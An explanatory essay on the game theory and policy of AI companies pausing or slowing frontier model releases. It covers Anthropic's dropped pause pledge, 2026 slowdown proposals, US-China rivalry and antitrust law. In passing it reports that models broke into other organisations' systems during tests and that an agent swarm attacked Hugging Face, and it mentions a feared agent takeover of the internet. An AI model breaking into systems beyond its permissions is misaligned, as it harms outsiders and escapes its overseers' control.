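Holding back could also give researchers time to make models safer. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models show many of the faults researchers need to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

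The case for pausing assumes that safety research needs time more than it needs newer models. That is clearly true of some work, such as repairing test environments and monitoring systems. It is less certain for alignment, because a method that works on today's models may fail on their successors. A company that pauses alone also gains time only for its own models, while its rivals release theirs on schedule.

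A third argument is that restraint earns trust. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. This is plausible when a model's faults harm the customers who use it. A law firm that has filed invented cases in court has good reason to prefer a supplier that delays a model until it invents fewer cases. But customers lose nothing when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, and they seldom hear about models a company decided not to release. The commercial reward for restraint is therefore likely to be smallest where outsiders bear the harm.

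Finally, other companies may follow a good example. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, in September 2023. OpenAI also quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, though on weaker terms. Both steps required much less sacrifice than delaying a model, and there is less sign that companies copy restraint that requires more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed a version of Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, yet Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have tested them thoroughly, but it did not visibly slow down.

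### The case against holding back alone

Companies most often argue against pausing by saying that a less careful rival would take the lead. In the example above, the careful company's pause would backfire only if it raised the careless company's risk from 3% to more than about 4%. That could happen if customers, investors and researchers moved to the careless company and helped it go faster. The less risk a company itself adds, the less its pause achieves and the more easily the pause backfires.

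Every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all treated that as a reason not to hold back, none would pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so neither can assume that it adds little risk.

Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a real cost, but it is hard to combine with the first argument. If a rival soon releases an equally capable model, patients can benefit from that one. If no rival can, the company has a lead and can afford to wait. A short delay may also matter little where other steps take longer, since a new drug usually spends years in clinical trials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does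 their job, without really arguing for it. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes the blog thezvi.)

A stronger objection is that wide use reveals faults that testers miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular kind of bad answer once in 10 million conversations. A thousand testers who each had ten conversations a day for a month would produce 300,000 conversations and have only a 3% chance of seeing it. If 100 million people each had one conversation, it would appear about ten times. This argument works for mild faults that are easy to correct, but not for catastrophic ones, and a gradual release would reveal many of the mild faults anyway.

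A company that falls behind may also lose money, staff and influence over how others build AI. Google's experience suggests that a rich company can recover, though a start-up in its position might have run out of money first. Google lost the early lead in chatbots while it withheld LaMDA, but its Gemini 4 models later had the lowest hallucination rates among the leading models.

A company's influence also does little for safety if the company never risks losing it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Delaying the sale would not have made any model safer by itself, but the sale gave Anthropic many new owners who want it to grow.

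### Why both companies release

A simple game shows how two companies can end up with a result that neither wants. Suppose each has a new model that it suspects is unsafe, and must choose whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. Each number measures how good an outcome is for one company.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
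| **A releases** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by releasing and only 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

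Promising to hold back doesn't solve the problem, because each company would still gain by breaking the promise. A company that wanted the money only for safety research would make the same choice as a greedy one if it valued the outcomes the same way.

These payoffs cover only the two companies. Suppose each release also does 4 points of harm to the public. The combined total for the companies and the public is then 6 if both hold back, 1 if one releases and −6 if both do. If the models are safe and each release instead brings the public 4 points of benefit, the total is 6 if both hold back and 10 if both release. Two companies that agreed to hold back in that case would be a cartel, withholding safe, useful products. The companies' own payoffs are the same in both cases, so the game can explain why they fail to hold back together, but not whether they should.

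### How penalties and trust change the game

Now suppose an inspector has probability q of catching a company that releases an unsafe model, and the company pays a penalty s if caught. The company's expected penalty for releasing an unsafe model is q × s.

If B holds back, A expects 5 − qs from releasing, which is worse than 3 once the expected penalty, qs, exceeds 2. If B releases, A expects 1 − qs from releasing, which is worse than 0 once qs exceeds 1. So once qs exceeds 2, holding back is the best choice whatever the other company does. A penalty of 2.5 works only if the chance of detection is above 80%, while a penalty of 10 needs a chance above 20%. Anyone can detect a model's release, but detecting a skipped safeguard takes an auditor with good access.

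If the penalty is too small, the stable result can be that one company releases and the other holds back. When qs is 1.5, a company expects 3.5 from releasing alone, compared with 3 if both hold back. But if both release, each expects −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by holding back. The company that releases could easily be the less careful one.

A company's expected loss depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators can raise the chance of detection, but the expected loss is still zero if there is no penalty. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, though it worries some companies more than others.

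The game also changes if releasing alone becomes less attractive. Without the penalty, a company might get only 2 from releasing alone, for example because customers avoid models that no outsider has checked. If both companies are holding back, neither gains by switching, because it would get 2 instead of 3. If both are releasing, a company that switched would get 0 instead of 1. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

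Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. A expects 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 from releasing, so holding back is better if p is above 50%. In this version, a credible promise or an outsider's report can lead A to hold back by raising p above that threshold. In the original game, A would have released even if it were certain that B would hold back, because it would have gotten 5 by releasing.

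Companies have begun offering to hold back if their rivals do too. Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Such an offer can succeed if the company would rather wait with its rivals than release alone. If releasing alone is worth much more to the company, it will be tempted to break the agreement even when it can verify that its rivals are waiting.

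Companies also face each other repeatedly. In the original game, each could hold back as long as the other did, and release every model from then on if the other released one. A company that released first would get 5 once and then 1 each time, instead of 3 each time. Holding back would be at least as good for a company if each model mattered to it at least half as much as the one before. But the threat of retaliation would not deter a company that could win the race permanently with one model, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

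### What the research on AI races adds

Researchers have studied more detailed versions of these games. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identified five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Each one corresponds to a number in the games above:

- **More trust** raises p, a company's confidence that its rival will hold back.
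- **A larger shared benefit** raises the 3 that each gets when both hold back.
- **Less exposure** raises the 0 that a company gets when it holds back alone.
- **A smaller advantage** lowers the 5 from releasing alone.
- **A worse shared outcome** lowers the 1 that each gets when both release.

Exposure, or how much a company loses by holding back alone, is perhaps the easiest factor to overlook. If a company that held back alone in the second game got 0.5 rather than 0, it would need to be only 33% confident that its rival would also hold back, down from 50%. Sharing safety research might reduce exposure, because the company that waited would fall less far behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended such collaboration, along with more outside oversight and efforts to correct mistaken beliefs about how fierce the race is. They argued from general theory and did not test their proposals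 on real companies.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an influential model of a race between AI developers. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows developers down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

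The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a developer minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. At 0, it is as good as winning. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead over the next developer ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose more safety, the second developer would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

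Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when developers know more about one another's capabilities, because a leader with a narrow lead then knows exactly how much safety it can give up and still stay ahead. This is a reason for caution about publishing detailed measures of who is ahead, but it doesn't count against checking safeguards, because the model leaves out the agreements and penalties that such checks would support.

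The Anh Han and colleagues have studied races in which companies gradually copy whatever has worked best for others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a version in which two safe companies get 1 each per round and two unsafe ones get 2 each. If only one company is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and its safe rival gets 0.6. Being unsafe brings a higher payoff in every round, and the harm comes only later, as risk builds up. Unlike companies in a prisoner's dilemma, these two would have no reason to agree on safety unless they took the later risk seriously.

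*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that an unsafe company is discovered and loses its benefit for the round. With the same numbers, a company facing a safe rival does better by being safe once the chance of discovery exceeds about 58%. This calculation leaves out the prize for finishing first, and a large prize would raise that threshold.

In 2021, Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira used a model of this kind to compare penalties for all risk-taking with penalties only for companies that break a safety agreement. They found that punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off, because it also discourages fast development when the risk is small and the benefit is large. Results were better when companies could choose whether to join an agreement but were penalized if they joined and then broke it. AI companies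 have not yet made an agreement of this kind. Their joint promises so far have been voluntary to join and set no penalties, so keeping them is largely voluntary too.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would temporarily pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

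Among Anthropic's reasons for giving up its promise to pause was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. The ambiguous evidence explains why that didn't happen, but doubt about a danger is not in itself a reason to give up a promise to pause.

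Anthropic also said that the US government had moved slowly on safety and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that the highest of its five security levels for model weights was not yet possible. A company shouldn't promise safeguards that nobody can build, but under the old policy Anthropic would have had to wait until it could build them. It decided that the downsides of waiting might be too great. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the promise openly rather than keeping it in name by weakening the safeguards it required.

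Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the argument from competition most directly. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

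The new policy includes promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
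| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safety is at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise fits the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a developer with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. The second fits the game in which both companies prefer to wait if they trust each other. But none of the promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it. It also judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are safe.

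In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. This loss of confidence matters because companies that would hold back if they trusted one another need promises they can rely on, and Anthropic showed that it would withdraw one it expected to become burdensome.

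### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic then began to argue for a coordinated slowdown. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark compared the industry to a car with an accelerator and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). According to Fudan University's summary of the proposal, Anthropic believes that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one.

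In July, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed for an international slowdown. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics replied that the employees could simply stop doing the work. But one researcher's resignation doesn't stop a project, and Fortune (2026) cited experts who thought that even a whole company could not credibly slow down alone without the risk of losing its position to less cautious rivals. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws urged the companies to work together.

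In a policy statement published by OpenAI on 9 September, Lehane wrote that the company would slow or stop a system if it could not make the system safe enough, and that safety should come first in a conflict. Unlike Anthropic's new policy, the statement doesn't make slowing or stopping depend on what competitors do. But OpenAI decides what risk is unacceptable, and its Preparedness Framework lets it relax some safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

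Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" three days later. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked for the rest from others as well as itself. Amodei stressed that he wanted to slow development, not halt it.

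Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that two days earlier Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed with the idea of slowing down. A slowdown would make it less urgent to buy Nvidia's chips.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can sometimes delay a model without an agreement among rivals. Such delays don't resolve Amodei's worry that models across the industry are improving faster than anyone can make them safe, since each company could fix one model and still move too quickly to the next.

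In November, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped newly trained models from helping with research on their successors for 14 days. It also moved more than 100 employees from improving models' abilities to alignment and security. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the postponement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would bind his rivals too.

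Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. The delay shows that a company can take some steps that put it at a disadvantage without waiting for its rivals, even if it won't promise to do so indefinitely. It is too early to know whether Anthropic will lose customers over the delay or whether other companies will follow.

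Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they train and test a model, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. The two-company game leaves out this option. A company that can't wait may still be able to add better safeguards to a model or release it only to customers it has checked.

#### The objection from Washington

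The US government objected that slowing down could let China win. President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. If they are right, the gain from racing is enormous, and there would be no later chance to punish a country that broke an agreement.

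In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how decisive a lead in AI would be. He asks which abilities the lead would cover and how long it would last, and points out that manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But a smaller, more temporary advantage from leading would make it easier for both sides to wait.

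*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this reasoning to countries and finds four possible situations: both countries choose to pause, both race, one pauses while the other races, or both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The New Indian Express interprets the model to mean that the country that is behind stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China might therefore do more for a joint slowdown than export controls, although controls could still preserve an American lead.

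Any agreement would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. China's reaction was also hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

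These are serious obstacles to an agreement with China, but they are a weaker objection to short delays by American companies. If those companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay would use up only part of their lead.

### How competition law limits agreements

American companies may violate antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that lawyers could describe such a deal as rivals agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers who won a lawsuit over it could recover three times their losses. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

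US courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the more lenient "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A second article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will apply the rule of reason to honest safety research. That would help companies that want to share test results or study faults together.

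Antitrust law might not protect an agreement between AI companies to pause. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public, but the court held that even the rule of reason does not allow a defense that competition itself is too dangerous. A court could reject the same argument from AI companies that agreed to delay their models. The law firm Holland & Knight says a law on joint research and production gives only partial protection, so companies may need the government's involvement or a new exemption from Congress.

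Amodei has asked for such an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his plan would help established companies at the expense of new ones. Amodei answered a similar charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). His critics have a point, because companies that hold back together may profit whether or not their models are dangerous. A narrow exemption could limit this problem by covering only specific safety measures, letting officials attend the talks, banning discussion of prices or customers, and expiring after a year or two.

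Congress could also require every frontier company to wait, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Competition law doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, as long as it decides independently.
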